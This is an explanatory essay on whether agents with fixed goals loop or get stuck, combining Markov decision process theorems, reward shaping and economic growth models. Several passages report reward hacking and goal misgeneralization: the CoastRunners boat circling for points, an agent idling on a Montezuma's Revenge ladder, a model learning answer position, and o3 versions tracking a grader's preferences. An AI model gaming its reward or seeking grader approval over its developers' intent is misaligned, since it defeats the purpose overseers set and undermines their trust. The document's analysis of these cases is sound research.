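# Do Agents with Fixed Terminal Goals Fall into Repetitive or Stuck Behavior?

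## What a fixed goal is, and what counts as repetitive or stuck

In AI research and decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of goals. A terminal goal is one the agent pursues for its own sake, and a fixed goal is a terminal goal that the agent's learning and reasoning never change. Many people expect an agent with a fixed goal, however intelligent, to repeat itself or get stuck, because they think it will have no reason to do anything else once it has found what serves the goal.

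Two game-playing programs each learned under a scoring rule that never changed, but only one ended up going in circles, so a fixed scoring rule cannot by itself explain the difference. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a program learning the boat-racing game CoastRunners abandoned the race and circled a lagoon, hitting the same three targets for points. DeepMind's AlphaZero, described in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017), started with the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. Its only feedback was the result of each game (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss). AlphaZero worked out all twelve of the openings most popular with human players and played each of them often during training.

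### Goals, rewards and policies

An agent pursues an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) illustrates how instrumental goals differ from terminal ones with the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. Eating vegetables is a terminal goal if she enjoys them, but an instrumental one if she dislikes the taste and eats them for her health. In the second case, if she learns that vegetables do nothing for her health, she will stop eating them and look for something that works, but her terminal goal will not have changed. A fixed terminal goal therefore leaves an agent free to change most of what it tries to do from day to day.

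*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) calls a terminal goal a "final goal" and argues that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. Philosophers and AI researchers dispute whether advanced AI would have goals that stay fixed. "Fixed" here means only that the agent's own learning and reasoning don't change the goal. A goal can be fixed in this sense even if a programmer later rewrites it.

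Researchers mostly use the Markov decision process to make exact statements about repetition. It models a world with states, actions, rewards and chances of moving between states, where the next step depends only on the present state and action. Marklund and colleagues use one with three states, which we can picture as a waiting room, a doorway and a prize. The agent has two actions, "move" and "stay". Moving out of the waiting room rarely succeeds, say one try in a hundred. Moving from the doorway always leads to the prize, and from the prize the agent always returns to the waiting room.

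A reward function assigns a number to each step of the agent's behavior. Here it gives 0 in the waiting room, −1 in the doorway and, say, 20 at the prize. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing its next action, such as "always move." Under that policy, a round takes about 102 steps and earns 19, or roughly 0.19 per step, which is the best the agent can do. Standing in the doorway forever earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

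Now suppose the designer gets one number wrong, and the doorway gives a reward of +1. "Always move" then yields 21 per round, or about 0.21 per step. Standing in the doorway yields 1 per step, so the best policy is to stand there forever. The error is small compared with the reward of 20, but it turns the worst policy into the best one. The correct reward function also produces an agent that repeats itself, since "always move" cycles through the same three states forever. An observer therefore couldn't tell which agent had gone wrong by checking which one repeats itself.

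One more quantity affects what is best. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. With a discount factor γ, rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are worth r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … in total. Take a prize of 20 that lies thirty steps away. At γ = 0.99 it is worth about 14.8 now. At γ = 0.9 it is worth about 0.85, which is less than a single point in hand. Two agents can thus want the same prize, and one of them will never set out for it. (The per-step averages above involve no discounting: they count a distant reward as fully as a near one.)

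### Repeated actions, repeated outcomes, and a goal that stays the same

An agent may repeat its actions, produce the same outcome over and over, or simply keep the same goal. These can occur separately, but the intuition about fixed goals conflates them.

An agent can produce the same outcome again and again without repeating its actions. Consider a factory whose only purpose is to make identical paperclips, like the paperclip maximizer in Nick Bostrom's thought experiment. Ore runs out, machines wear down and suppliers go bankrupt, and a manager who wants more paperclips next year than this year may have to invent a new alloy or a new kind of mine. Actions can also repeat while outcomes vary. An astronomer who points the same telescope at the same patch of sky every night, with the same settings, may see something different each time. And a goal can stay constant while neither actions nor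 outcomes repeat, as with a doctor who wants her patients well and meets a new case every morning.

Whether something counts as a repeat also depends on how finely one describes it. In the three-state model this is clear, because a cycle is a sequence of states that returns to its start and is then repeated. Outside such models, no two laps of a boat are exactly alike. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) similarly makes novelty depend on the observer. It defines an open-ended process as one that from time to time, over an infinite horizon, produces elements that an observer considers novel. Someone who sees only "a chess game, again" and someone who follows the moves can therefore disagree about whether AlphaZero is repeating itself, and both can be right.

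### Stuck and settled

An agent that repeats itself or idles is stuck if a better course, by its own goal, is available to it, and settled if nothing else would serve its goal better. Even plain repetition is therefore not always a fault. A man who eats at the same café every day because it is the best in town is settled. If he would like the café next door more but has never tried it, he is stuck, even if he feels content. A better course counts as available if the agent could take it, whether or not the agent knows it exists.

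Whether an agent counts as stuck depends on whose goal is used to judge it. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to use a ladder to fetch a key and complete a level. Marklund and colleagues describe an agent whose reward function came from human judgments instead of the game's score. This was a proxy reward, a measurable reward used in place of what the designer wants. It gave high reward for being high on the ladder, since a player on the way to success would be there. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there indefinitely, because completing the level would have ended the game and stopped the proxy reward.

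Anyone who wanted the level completed would call this agent stuck, but staying on the ladder serves the proxy reward. A more intelligent agent with the same goal would also stay there, and would find the rung sooner. This assumes that the agent's own goal is to collect the proxy reward, which is often not true of trained systems.

### The reward in training and the goal of the trained system

In the Markov decision process above, the reward function is the agent's terminal goal, because the agent is by definition whatever maximizes it. In machine learning, a reward function is a tool for changing the agent. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people confuse these two roles. Reward makes the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations, but this alone does not make the agent want reward. Suppose an agent earns reward only for reaching a certain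 object, and that object is always the only red thing in sight. Training then equally favors agents that seek the object, agents that seek red things and agents that seek reward. Turner limits the argument to methods that adjust a policy directly from reward, without planning through a model of the world.

Experiments support the main point. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, describe a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. Language models can also learn the wrong goal. In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026), the correct answer to every multiple-choice question in a training set was option A. The reward was accurate on every question,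 but the model learned to pursue the answer's position. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) states more generally that if a training environment fits two goals equally well, and the goals recommend very different behavior elsewhere, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one while keeping all its skill.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured what trained agents preferred. They trained 108 agents to find an object of a given color and shape, such as a red cross, in small mazes. They then trained 96 of these agents a second time, with either the same target or a different one. Next they put every agent in mazes with two objects, covering all 276 possible pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. The reward function had never covered such choices, but they were still fairly consistent.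 A single score per object, fitted on some of the pairs, predicted the more frequent choice in about 90% of the others. Preferences from the first round of training also persisted after the second, including preferences for features that the second target lacked. These agents had something like stable goals, which could not have been inferred from the reward function used at the end of training.

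Sometimes reward does become the target. Højmark and colleagues took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from successive stages of a training run without safety training. They used invented documents to teach one copy of each version that its grader liked a certain coding style and that its users or developers liked the opposite. They taught a second copy the reverse. The later the version, the more its behavior followed the grader's supposed preference. *Physics of RL*, a toy mathematical model, suggests that more varied training makes this outcome more likely. Still, a model may seek a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to separate the two. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* rejects the common view that o3 merely sought reward within each episode and concludes that the better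 reading is "we can't tell what it is".

Watching an agent more closely also doesn't show whether its repeated behavior comes from a goal or from a habit with no goal behind it, as long as conditions stay the same. Shah's *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* compares two tic-tac-toe players, one that works out the best move from the rules and one that looks up each move in a giant table. They play identically until someone changes the rules so that three in a row loses. The first player then adapts, while the second keeps making its old moves and loses to nearly anyone.

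This limits what the evidence on repetition can show. Theorems about Markov decision processes apply directly to agents with fixed goals, because in those theorems the goal and the reward are the same thing. When a trained agent loops under a constant reward function, that is direct evidence only about that reward function and that training method. It is evidence about fixed terminal goals to the extent that the agent came to have the reward, or something close to it, as its goal. The same caution applies to trained agents that don't get stuck. AlphaZero is better evidence than most because it searches ahead for promising positions before each move, but it too relies on learned estimates of which positions are promising.

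### Learning process, finished policy, deployed model

AlphaZero's varied openings come from its training, which is different from the policy that training produces. While learning, a program changes its policy in response to results, and its designers usually add randomness so that it tries different actions. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) describe training the program on chess and nine variants of it. They added noise to its initial move preferences, and for the first 30 moves of each training game, counting both sides, they drew moves at random in proportion to how promising the search had found them. After that, the program played its top choice.

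A trained policy has no such randomness unless someone adds it back. Tomašev and colleagues call the trained AlphaZero "approximately deterministic", meaning that it plays nearly the same game every time if given the same amount of search. They wanted 10,000 different games, so they again drew the first 20 moves at random. Organizers of computer chess events face the same problem. According to *The future of computer chess tournaments*, the Top Chess Engine Competition bars prepared opening books and learning between games, and it avoids repeated games by starting them from a selected set of positions. This varies the games without changing the engines' goal of winning.

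A deployed model is a finished policy plus the inputs people give it, the setting that controls how randomly it picks among likely outputs, any memory or tools, and later updates from its developer. Each of these additions can start or break a loop. A loss of variety during training, a loop in a finished policy, and a chatbot that repeats a sentence may look alike but have unrelated causes.

### Three questions for every case

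To find out whether a fixed goal is to blame for a given kind of repetition, one can ask:

1. Is the repetition best by the agent's own goal?
2. Would letting the goal change remove it?
3. Would some other change remove it while the goal stays fixed?

The agent has settled if the answer to the first question is yes, and it is stuck if the answer is no. The other two questions have to be considered together. Almost any behavior would stop if the agent's goal changed, so showing that a new goal would end a loop proves little. The fixed goal is the obstacle only if nothing short of a new goal would end the loop.

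Two copies of the fully trained AlphaZero might play each other to the same draw again and again. Chess players widely believe that perfect play by both sides ends in a draw. If so, neither copy could do better against a perfect opponent, and the repetition is probably a case of settling. The pattern would break if one copy came to value novelty, but a few random opening moves or a different starting position would also break it without changing the goal of winning.

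## Optimal behavior over time: when it settles into a cycle and when it never repeats

The intuition that a fixed goal leads to repetitive behavior is right in one kind of world. Suppose the world has finitely many states, each action in a given state always has the same result, and the agent knows all of this in advance, including the rewards. If the agent wants the highest average reward per step over an endless future, it can do no better than enter a certain loop and repeat it forever. This is a theorem, and its short proof also helps explain why the best behavior need not repeat in other settings.

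### The best cycle

We can draw such a world as a map, with a point for each state and an arrow for each action. An agent whose policy always picks the same action in the same state follows the arrows until it returns to a point it has already visited, and from there it must take the same arrows again. Asadi, Chatterjee and de Raaij (2025), in *Lower Bound on Howard Policy Iteration for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, describe this route as a lasso: a path without repeats, followed by a simple cycle that goes on forever. A simple cycle passes through no state twice before it closes.

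The path leading to the loop has a finite length, so the average over an endless future depends only on the loop. For this long-run average, the best policy based only on the current state does as well as any policy that uses the whole history.

Tranos and Proutiere (2021) prove in *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* that no elaborate loop, such as a figure of eight, beats the best simple one. A three-state example shows why.

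| Move | Reward |
|---|---|
| Stay at A | 2 |
| A to B | 1 |
| B to A | 5 |
| B to C | 3 |
| C to A | 4 |

Staying at A earns an average of 2 per step. Going back and forth between A and B earns 6 in two steps, an average of 3. The round trip A, B, C, A earns 8 in three steps, an average of about 2.67. Joining the last two gives the longer loop A, B, A, B, C, A, which earns 14 in five steps. Its average of 2.8 lies between the averages of its two parts.

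This always happens. One can cut any long loop at the points where it crosses itself until only simple cycles remain. If the long loop C has |C| steps and contains the simple cycle Cᵢ, of length |Cᵢ|, mᵢ times, its average reward g(C) is

g(C) = Σ (mᵢ|Cᵢ| / |C|) · g(Cᵢ).

The long loop's average is thus a weighted average of its simple cycles' averages, so it can't exceed the highest of them. A finite world has only finitely many simple cycles, so one of these has the highest average of any. Tranos and Proutiere assume the agent can get from any state to any other. Without that assumption, the agent heads for the best cycle it can reach.

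An agent that alternates between A and B forever has settled into a cycle. Discounting can change which repeating pattern the agent settles into. An agent that leaves A for B gets 1 instead of 2 on this step and 5 instead of 2 on the next, so it loses one point now and gains three a step later. With a discount factor γ, leaving is better if 3γ is greater than 1. The best policy is therefore to stay at A when γ is below 1/3 and to alternate between A and B when γ is above 1/3. (The full totals, 2/(1 − γ) for staying and (1 + 5γ)/(1 − γ²) for alternating, give the same threshold, and the trip through C is never the best choice.)

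The theorem guarantees only that *some* best policy ends in a cycle; other best policies may never repeat. An agent that cares about the long-run average could alternate between A and B but detour through C on its tenth trip, its hundredth, its thousandth and so on. The share of its time spent on detours shrinks toward zero, so it still averages 3, yet it never settles into an exact cycle. If the reward for going from C to A were 5 instead of 4, both loops would average 3, and the agent could use the digits of π to choose between them forever without lowering its average.

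Even with complete knowledge, the agent may also take a long time to find its best cycle, depending on its method. Richard Karp's 1978 method takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of arrows. Howard's policy iteration, another popular method, can take much longer. It starts from any policy and in each round switches every state to the action that looks best given the current policy. Zhong and Ye (2026), in *Policy Iteration Is Not Polynomial for Deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, built deterministic worlds in which the number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of states. In their discounted worlds, the policy steps through the binary numbers in order, although each state offers at most two actions. An agent that improved itself this way could keep changing its habits for an extremely long time while its goal and its world stayed the same. If it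 instead changed only the most profitable action in each round, it would finish in a reasonable time.

Having to learn the rewards can also keep an agent from settling into a cycle. In the main theorem of their paper, Tranos and Proutiere consider an agent that knows where each action leads but has to learn the rewards, which vary randomly around a fixed average. To do well in every world of this kind, the agent generally has to keep trying actions outside the best cycle. These trials become rarer but never stop. Their number grows at least logarithmically with time, so the required number roughly doubles between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000.

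### Why finite machines repeat whatever their goals are

A cruder argument applies to all deterministic agents, optimal or not, and needs no assumption about their goals. Suppose the agent has m possible internal states and the world has n. The agent's internal state includes everything about it that affects what it does: its memory, its beliefs, its present goal and any rule by which that goal changes. If the agent and the world are both deterministic, their present pair of states determines the next pair. There are only m × n possible pairs, so within m × n steps at least one pair must occur a second time. From then on, the agent and the world repeat the sequence of states that followed the first occurrence.

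An agent that drops its goal whenever it gets bored and picks another by a fixed rule will still repeat itself. Its boredom and current goal are part of its internal state, and eventually that whole state, including its memories, will recur with the world in the same condition. The agent will then go through the same goals in the same order. A rule for inventing new goals doesn't prevent this if the agent's memory is finite. A fixed goal isn't the cause of this kind of repetition, since letting the goal change doesn't stop it. Unlimited memory, an endless world or an element of chance would remove it.

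In practice the argument hardly constrains an agent's behavior. If describing the agent and its world together takes 300 bits, about as much as a short line of text, there are 2³⁰⁰ joint states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. The agent could in principle go through all of them before repeating one. At a billion billion steps per second, this would take about 2 × 10⁷² seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

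This number is an upper limit, and loops can start much sooner, as they do in the world of A, B and C. But a deterministic rule chosen at random from all possible rules for 2 × 10⁹⁰ states would typically run for about 2 × 10⁴⁵ steps before returning to an earlier state. So when a real program starts looping within minutes, the cause is more likely to be its policy, its reward or its surroundings than its finite memory.

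### What settles when chance enters

Exact cycles usually disappear once actions have uncertain results. In the world with a waiting room, a doorway and a prize, an agent that always moves might need 40 tries to leave the waiting room in one round and 230 in the next, so its history never repeats in a fixed pattern. The agent still takes the same action every time it is in a given place, though, and the share of time it spends in each place settles at about 98% in the waiting room and 1% each in the doorway and at the prize.

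These shares are the stationary distribution. Mutti, De Santi and Restelli (2022), in *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, define it as the limit over time of the probability of finding the agent in each state. They also recall the standard result that every Markov decision process has an optimal policy that is deterministic and depends only on the present state. So when outcomes are random, an agent still loses nothing by always taking the same action in the same state, but the states no longer recur in a fixed order.

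The shares also give another way to compute what a policy earns. *Convex Markov Games* (2024), a paper on settings with several agents, describes reward maximization this way. One multiplies the reward for each action in each state by how often the agent takes that action there, then adds up the results. In the waiting-room world, this gives the same average as adding up the rewards over a whole round and dividing by its length. Every visit counts the same, however many came before it, so mixing two ways of behaving gives a result between the two, as with the figure of eight. As long as the goal is a sum of such rewards and the agent knows its world, it doesn't need variety.

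### Best policies that are chaotic

In a world with infinitely many states, an agent can follow one rule forever and never return to an earlier state. Economists found cases of this in models of growth. In the simplest of these models, a planner starts each period with a stock of capital and decides how much to leave for the next period. Leaving less allows more consumption now. The planner maximizes a discounted sum of the returns from all periods. Boldrin and Montrucchio (1986), in *On the indeterminacy of capital accumulation paths*, proved that any twice-differentiable map from today's stock to tomorrow's can be an optimal policy if the discount factor is small enough, and showed how to construct a growth problem for which it is optimal.

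One such map is y = 4x(1 − x), with the stock measured on a scale from 0 to 1. A planner who starts at 0.3 moves to 0.84, then to about 0.54, 0.99, 0.02, 0.09 and 0.32, and never returns to exactly the same stock. The map is chaotic, so a second planner who starts at 0.301 soon follows a very different path, even though neither planner learns, acts randomly or changes goals.

A reward with this effect is easy to contrive. If the agent's penalty is the square of the distance between y and 4x(1 − x), following the map is optimal at any discount factor. Boldrin and Montrucchio's result is surprising because their problems obey the usual assumptions of growth theory, especially diminishing returns. Under diminishing returns, two moderate periods are worth at least as much as one rich period and one poor one, so one would expect a planner to avoid large swings.

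One can build such a problem by working backward from the desired map, h. Let U(x, y) = y·h(x) − y²/2 − Lx²/2, where L is a constant. For any x, U is highest at y = h(x). Let W(x) be that highest value, and let the return in each period be V(x, y) = U(x, y) − δW(y), where δ is the discount factor. A planner maximizes this period's return plus the discounted value of the future, V(x, y) + δW(y). This sum equals U(x, y), so the planner chooses y = h(x). The method works for any map and any discount factor, but V has diminishing returns only if δ is small enough that subtracting δW(y) doesn't create increasing returns. For the map 4x(1 − x), L = 32 and δ = 0.01 are enough, which means the planner gives the next period one hundredth of the weight of the present one.

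Later work showed that planners can be much more patient than that. For models with a single capital stock, Tapan Mitra and, separately, Kazuo Nishimura and Makoto Yano proved in 1996 that a cycle of period three can be optimal only if the discount factor is below (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. A continuous map with a cycle of period three also has cycles of every other length, and uncountably many starting points from which the stock never settles into any cycle. A stronger kind of disorder, called turbulence, occurs when the map stretches each of two neighboring ranges of stocks enough to cover both, as 4x(1 − x) does to the lower and upper halves of the range from 0 to 1. Turbulence requires a discount factor below 0.25.

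The second limit has a short proof, which also explains why more patient planners tend to behave more steadily. The proof compares two planners with the same goal and different stocks. Each puts a value on one extra unit of capital, and under diminishing returns the poorer planner values it more. The gap between them is defined as the difference in their stocks multiplied by the difference in these values. Each planner's choice is the best one at that planner's own valuation, and combining these two facts shows that today's gap is at least δ times tomorrow's, so the gap can grow by a factor of at most 1/δ per period. Chaos needs small differences to grow, but when the planners are patient (δ close to 1), the gap can grow only slightly each period.

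A turbulent map has three stocks, which we can call low, middle and high, such that low stays at low, middle goes to high and high goes to low (or the mirror image). In the map 4x(1 − x) they are 0, ½ and 1. One period later, planners who started at low and middle are as far apart as low and high, and so are planners who started at middle and high. If the gap between low and high is G, the gaps between low and middle and between middle and high must therefore each be at least δG. If the middle stock lies a fraction s of the way from low to high in stock and a fraction t of the way in value, these smaller gaps are stG and (1 − s)(1 − t)G, which can't both be larger than G/4. So δ can't exceed 0.25, and strictly diminishing returns rule out 0.25 itself.

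Whether a discount factor of 0.25 counts as extreme impatience depends on the length of a period. If a period is a year, no sensible planner is that impatient. If it is a generation of thirty years, 0.25 corresponds to about 0.955 per year, which is not unusual in economics. The argument also allows for milder irregularity in patient planners, since 1/δ is greater than 1 for every δ below 1.

Patience has this calming effect when combined with diminishing returns, but not in general. In the three-state world, patience made the agent leave A and enter a loop, and under the contrived squared penalty it makes no difference.

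### Goals that reward variety

The planner's irregular path is a by-product of its goal. Variety can also be the goal itself, for example when the agent must spread its visits evenly over the states of its world. The usual measure of evenness is entropy, −Σ d(s) log d(s), where d(s) is the share of time the agent spends in state s.

Imagine a hall with one room on the left and one on the right, and an agent that has to return to the hall after each visit to a room. If it always goes left, it spends half its time in the hall and half in the left room, and the entropy (with logarithms to base 2) is 1 bit. If it tosses a coin each time, the shares are a half, a quarter and a quarter, and the entropy rises to 1.5 bits. *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, which takes this kind of evenness as its objective, shows that an agent (*Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, 2018)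 can reach the maximum with a fixed rule that looks only at its present state. In the hall, such a rule has to include the coin. (The entropy bonus common in training is something else: it rewards an even choice among actions, wherever the actions lead.)

No fixed reward per visit would require the agent to toss the coin. If the left room gives more reward, the agent always goes left. If both rooms give the same, it may toss a coin, but always going left is just as good. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, prove this more generally for a broad class of goals that depend on the overall distribution of visits. They treat the problem as a game in which one player chooses the policy and the other sets the reward for each state and action. In the hall, the second player would lower the reward for whichever room the agent favored, until it favored neither.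 The goal of even coverage stays fixed while the reward for entering a given room keeps changing. According to *Convex Markov Games*, researchers have used goals of this class to find more creative ways of playing chess.

Yet an agent whose goal rewards variety can still repeat itself. An agent with a memory could cycle through left, hall, right, hall. This exact four-step cycle also yields 1.5 bits. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (*Maximum State Entropy Exploration*, 2023) describes a learning method with much the same result. Its agents learn to sweep through their world, and in a small example the best route visits every state once within the first 15 steps. With more time, such an agent could do no better than to repeat the sweep.

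Whether an agent relies on randomness or memory matters if it has only one try. Mutti and colleagues consider an agent that starts between two rooms, with just enough steps to explore both. Without memory, it has to choose a room at random each time it is back in the middle, so on some tries it explores one room twice and never enters the other. Its coverage is still perfectly even when averaged over infinitely many tries. An agent that remembers where it has been explores both rooms on every try and needs no randomness. Mutti and colleagues prove that some deterministic policy with memory is always best for a single try, whereas policies without memory generally fall short. They also prove that finding the best policy with memory is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists for every case unless P = NP.

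### What a reward on the present state cannot express

The problem with the two rooms is one example of a wider limit on Markov reward functions, which depend only on the latest step, as in all the examples with a fixed reward per move. Many researchers accept the reward hypothesis, that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximizing the expected sum of such a signal. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by asking which tasks a designer could convey to an agent through a Markov reward. In one version, the designer sorts all deterministic policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones. A reward function expresses the task if, from the starting state, every acceptable policy is optimal and every unacceptable policy yields less reward.

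Some tasks have no such reward function. In a simple example, there are two states with two actions in each, and the designer wants the agent to use a different action in each state. Two policies do this. If both are optimal, then both actions are optimal in each state, so using the same action in both states is optimal too. No reward function can therefore make only the two desired policies optimal. The same problem arises on a grid when the task is to keep moving in any one direction and the agent's state is only its position, because the reward can't depend on which way the agent moved before.

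Requests to be consistent and requests to be different can both lack a matching reward function because they compare one choice with another. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each of many small worlds, most of them with four states and three actions. In nearly every case, some of the sets had no matching reward function, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became more unlike one another. Some tasks still have no matching reward function even if the designer can also choose the discount factor or how actions change the state. Abel and colleagues also found an efficient method that produces a suitable reward function or reports that none exists.

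Bowling and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly which preferences a Markov reward can represent, and Abel and Ho restate the result in *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026). The preferences must satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms for rational choice under risk, plus a fifth, "Temporal γ-indifference". Roughly, the fifth axiom requires that past events make no difference to which continuation is better, and that delay only scales preferences down. Someone who enjoys a dish less because they had it yesterday violates this axiom, unless yesterday's dinner counts as part of today's state. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives conditions under which Markov rewards can express goals that combine several objectives or depend on attitudes to risk.

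Adding memory to the state often solves the problem. A reward machine is a small device that tracks the relevant part of the agent's history and sets the reward accordingly. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025), an agent that reaches a marketplace after completing its steps in the right order earns 1 if it has collected gold and 1.1 if it has collected platinum. This reward depends on the past, but it becomes an ordinary Markov reward once the state includes the machine's memory, so standard learning methods work. A designer could likewise reward an agent for entering a room only if it has not been there in the last hour. The best-cycle theorem still applies to the enlarged world if that world is finite and deterministic, but the cycle may now be long and varied.

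### Opponents who exploit a pattern

Repetition can also be a mistake for an agent that only wants to win. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails at the same moment. The first player wins a penny from the second if the coins match and loses a penny if they differ. If the second player shows heads with probability p and the first player knows p, the first player can win an average of |2p − 1| pennies per round by always showing the likelier side. That average is one penny if the second player always shows heads, a fifth of a penny if p is 0.6, and zero only if p is ½.

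The second player has the same goal in every round and pursues it best by being unpredictable, because the opponent may be looking for a pattern. A player who follows a fixed sequence, however complicated, loses every round to an opponent who has worked it out. Variety has no value in itself here, since showing heads every time would do equally well against an opponent who tosses a fair coin.

By the counting argument, a deterministic program with finite memory must eventually repeat itself if its opponent also does. With 300 bits of well-scrambled internal state, it might still be unpredictable to every opponent it ever meets. How much the program must vary its behavior to win therefore depends on how well its opponent can predict it.

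The same holds for games that unfold over many states. According to *Convex Markov Games*, A. M. Fink proved in 1964 that such games, with any number of players and discounted rewards, always have an equilibrium in which each player's rule stays the same over time. An equilibrium is a set of rules such that no player would gain by switching alone. The rules may tell players to choose at random, so a player can keep one rule forever and still vary its moves.

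Chess is different from matching pennies, where two perfect players would keep varying their moves. In chess, the players take turns and both see the whole board, so a player with a perfect strategy could announce it in advance without doing any worse. This is why two copies of AlphaZero might play the same draw every time.

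## Rewards that can be collected again and again

An agent that knows a finite, predictable world can do no better than to find the best cycle and stay in it. This becomes a problem for designers when the best cycle under their reward function is one they never thought of. The cause is usually a reward that the agent can collect, leave behind and collect again.

### Two learners that went in circles

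Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, tried to teach a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the program for driving toward the goal and did not penalize it for driving away. The bicycle ended up circling its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 meters. A rider on such a circle heads toward a distant goal for about half of each lap. The program earned reward during that half and lost none during the other, so every lap added to its total reward. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their explanation: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

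The boat that circled a lagoon in CoastRunners could also collect the same rewards repeatedly. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route and doesn't directly reward progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect how well a player was racing. But the targets reappear, and the program learned to time its turns so that it hit three of them just as they came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but it still scored on average 20 percent more than human players, and more than anyone could have scored by completing the course in the normal way.

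The program earned its points by the rules of the game. Unlike an agent that seizes control of its own reward signal, it didn't tamper with the score counter. If the score was its goal, it had settled on a behavior that served that goal, although anyone who wanted to see a race would call it stuck.

### When circling pays more than finishing

Suppose a boat can collect 3 points every 10 steps by circling, and the discount factor γ is 0.99. The first 3 points arrive after 10 steps, the next 3 after 20, and so on, so the loop is worth

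3γ¹⁰ + 3γ²⁰ + 3γ³⁰ + … = 3γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰) ≈ 28.4.

Suppose also that the finish line is 50 steps away, that crossing it ends the episode (one run of the game), and that the boat earns no other points on the way. A prize of P points at the finish is worth γ⁵⁰P now, or about 0.605P. Finishing is therefore worth more than looping only if P is more than 28.4/0.605, or about 46.9. The boat will keep circling if the prize is 40 points, even though a designer may think that generous compared with 3 points for a turn around the lagoon.

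Changing the agent's patience doesn't reliably help:

| Discount factor | Value of the loop | Prize needed at the finish |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 312 |
| 0.978 | 12.0 | 36.6 |
| 0.99 | 28.4 | 46.9 |
| 0.999 | 298 | 314 |

A very patient agent needs a large prize to finish because it gives full weight to all the laps it would lose. An impatient agent also needs a large prize because it discounts a reward 50 steps away even more heavily than it discounts the laps. The prize needed is smallest when γ is about 0.978, but it is still more than 36 points, so an agent offered 36 points for finishing would circle forever at any discount factor.

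Much of the loop's advantage comes from the rule that finishing ends the episode. If crossing the line instead sent the boat back to the start to race again, an agent that maximizes its average reward would compare circling, which earns 0.3 points per step, with racing, which earns P/50. It would race for any prize P above 15. The agent on the top rung in *Montezuma's Revenge* also stayed where it was because completing the level would have stopped it from collecting more reward.

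If the game stops after 100 steps and there is no discounting, circling to the end earns 30 points. If the prize for finishing is more than 15 points, the best plan is to circle for 50 steps and then head for the finish.

### Extra rewards that no loop can exploit

The bicycle rode in circles because of reward shaping, which adds rewards along the way to help an agent learn. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) identified which added rewards leave the best policy unchanged and traced some well-known failures of shaping to rewards that can change it.

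In Klassen's lecture slides on their work, a bicycle moves along a row of four positions with a goal at the right-hand end. Each ordinary move loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and there is no discounting. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move to the right. A move to the right now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back. It can repeat this forever, so its total can grow past any finite reward for reaching the goal.

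The designer can fix this by subtracting as many points for a move back as the bonus adds for the move forward. For example, the designer can give the four positions heights of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and add the change in height to the reward for each move. Going forward and back then loses the agent 2 points, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

Such heights are called a potential, written Φ(s) for a state s. With discounting, the added reward for a move from s to s′ is

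F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a route s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted sum of the added rewards is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

Every potential between the two ends of the route appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so only the potentials at the ends remain. If the route goes on forever, and if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the term for the far end shrinks to zero. The sum is then −Φ(s₀) whatever the agent does. The agent's policy doesn't affect where it starts, so the shaping adds the same amount to every policy's total and cannot change which one is best.

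A lap of a loop can still earn some added reward. Suppose the potential is minus the distance to the goal in meters, γ is 0.99, and the agent is 100 meters away. If it stands still, it receives −99 + 100 = 1 point of added reward at every step. Those points have a discounted total of 100, but riding to the goal by any route also earns a discounted total of 100, so the agent gains nothing by waiting or circling instead.

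If an episode can end in several states with different potentials, the term γᵀΦ(s_T) remains in the total shaping reward, and the agent may head for the wrong end state. Setting the potential to zero in every state where an episode can end avoids this.

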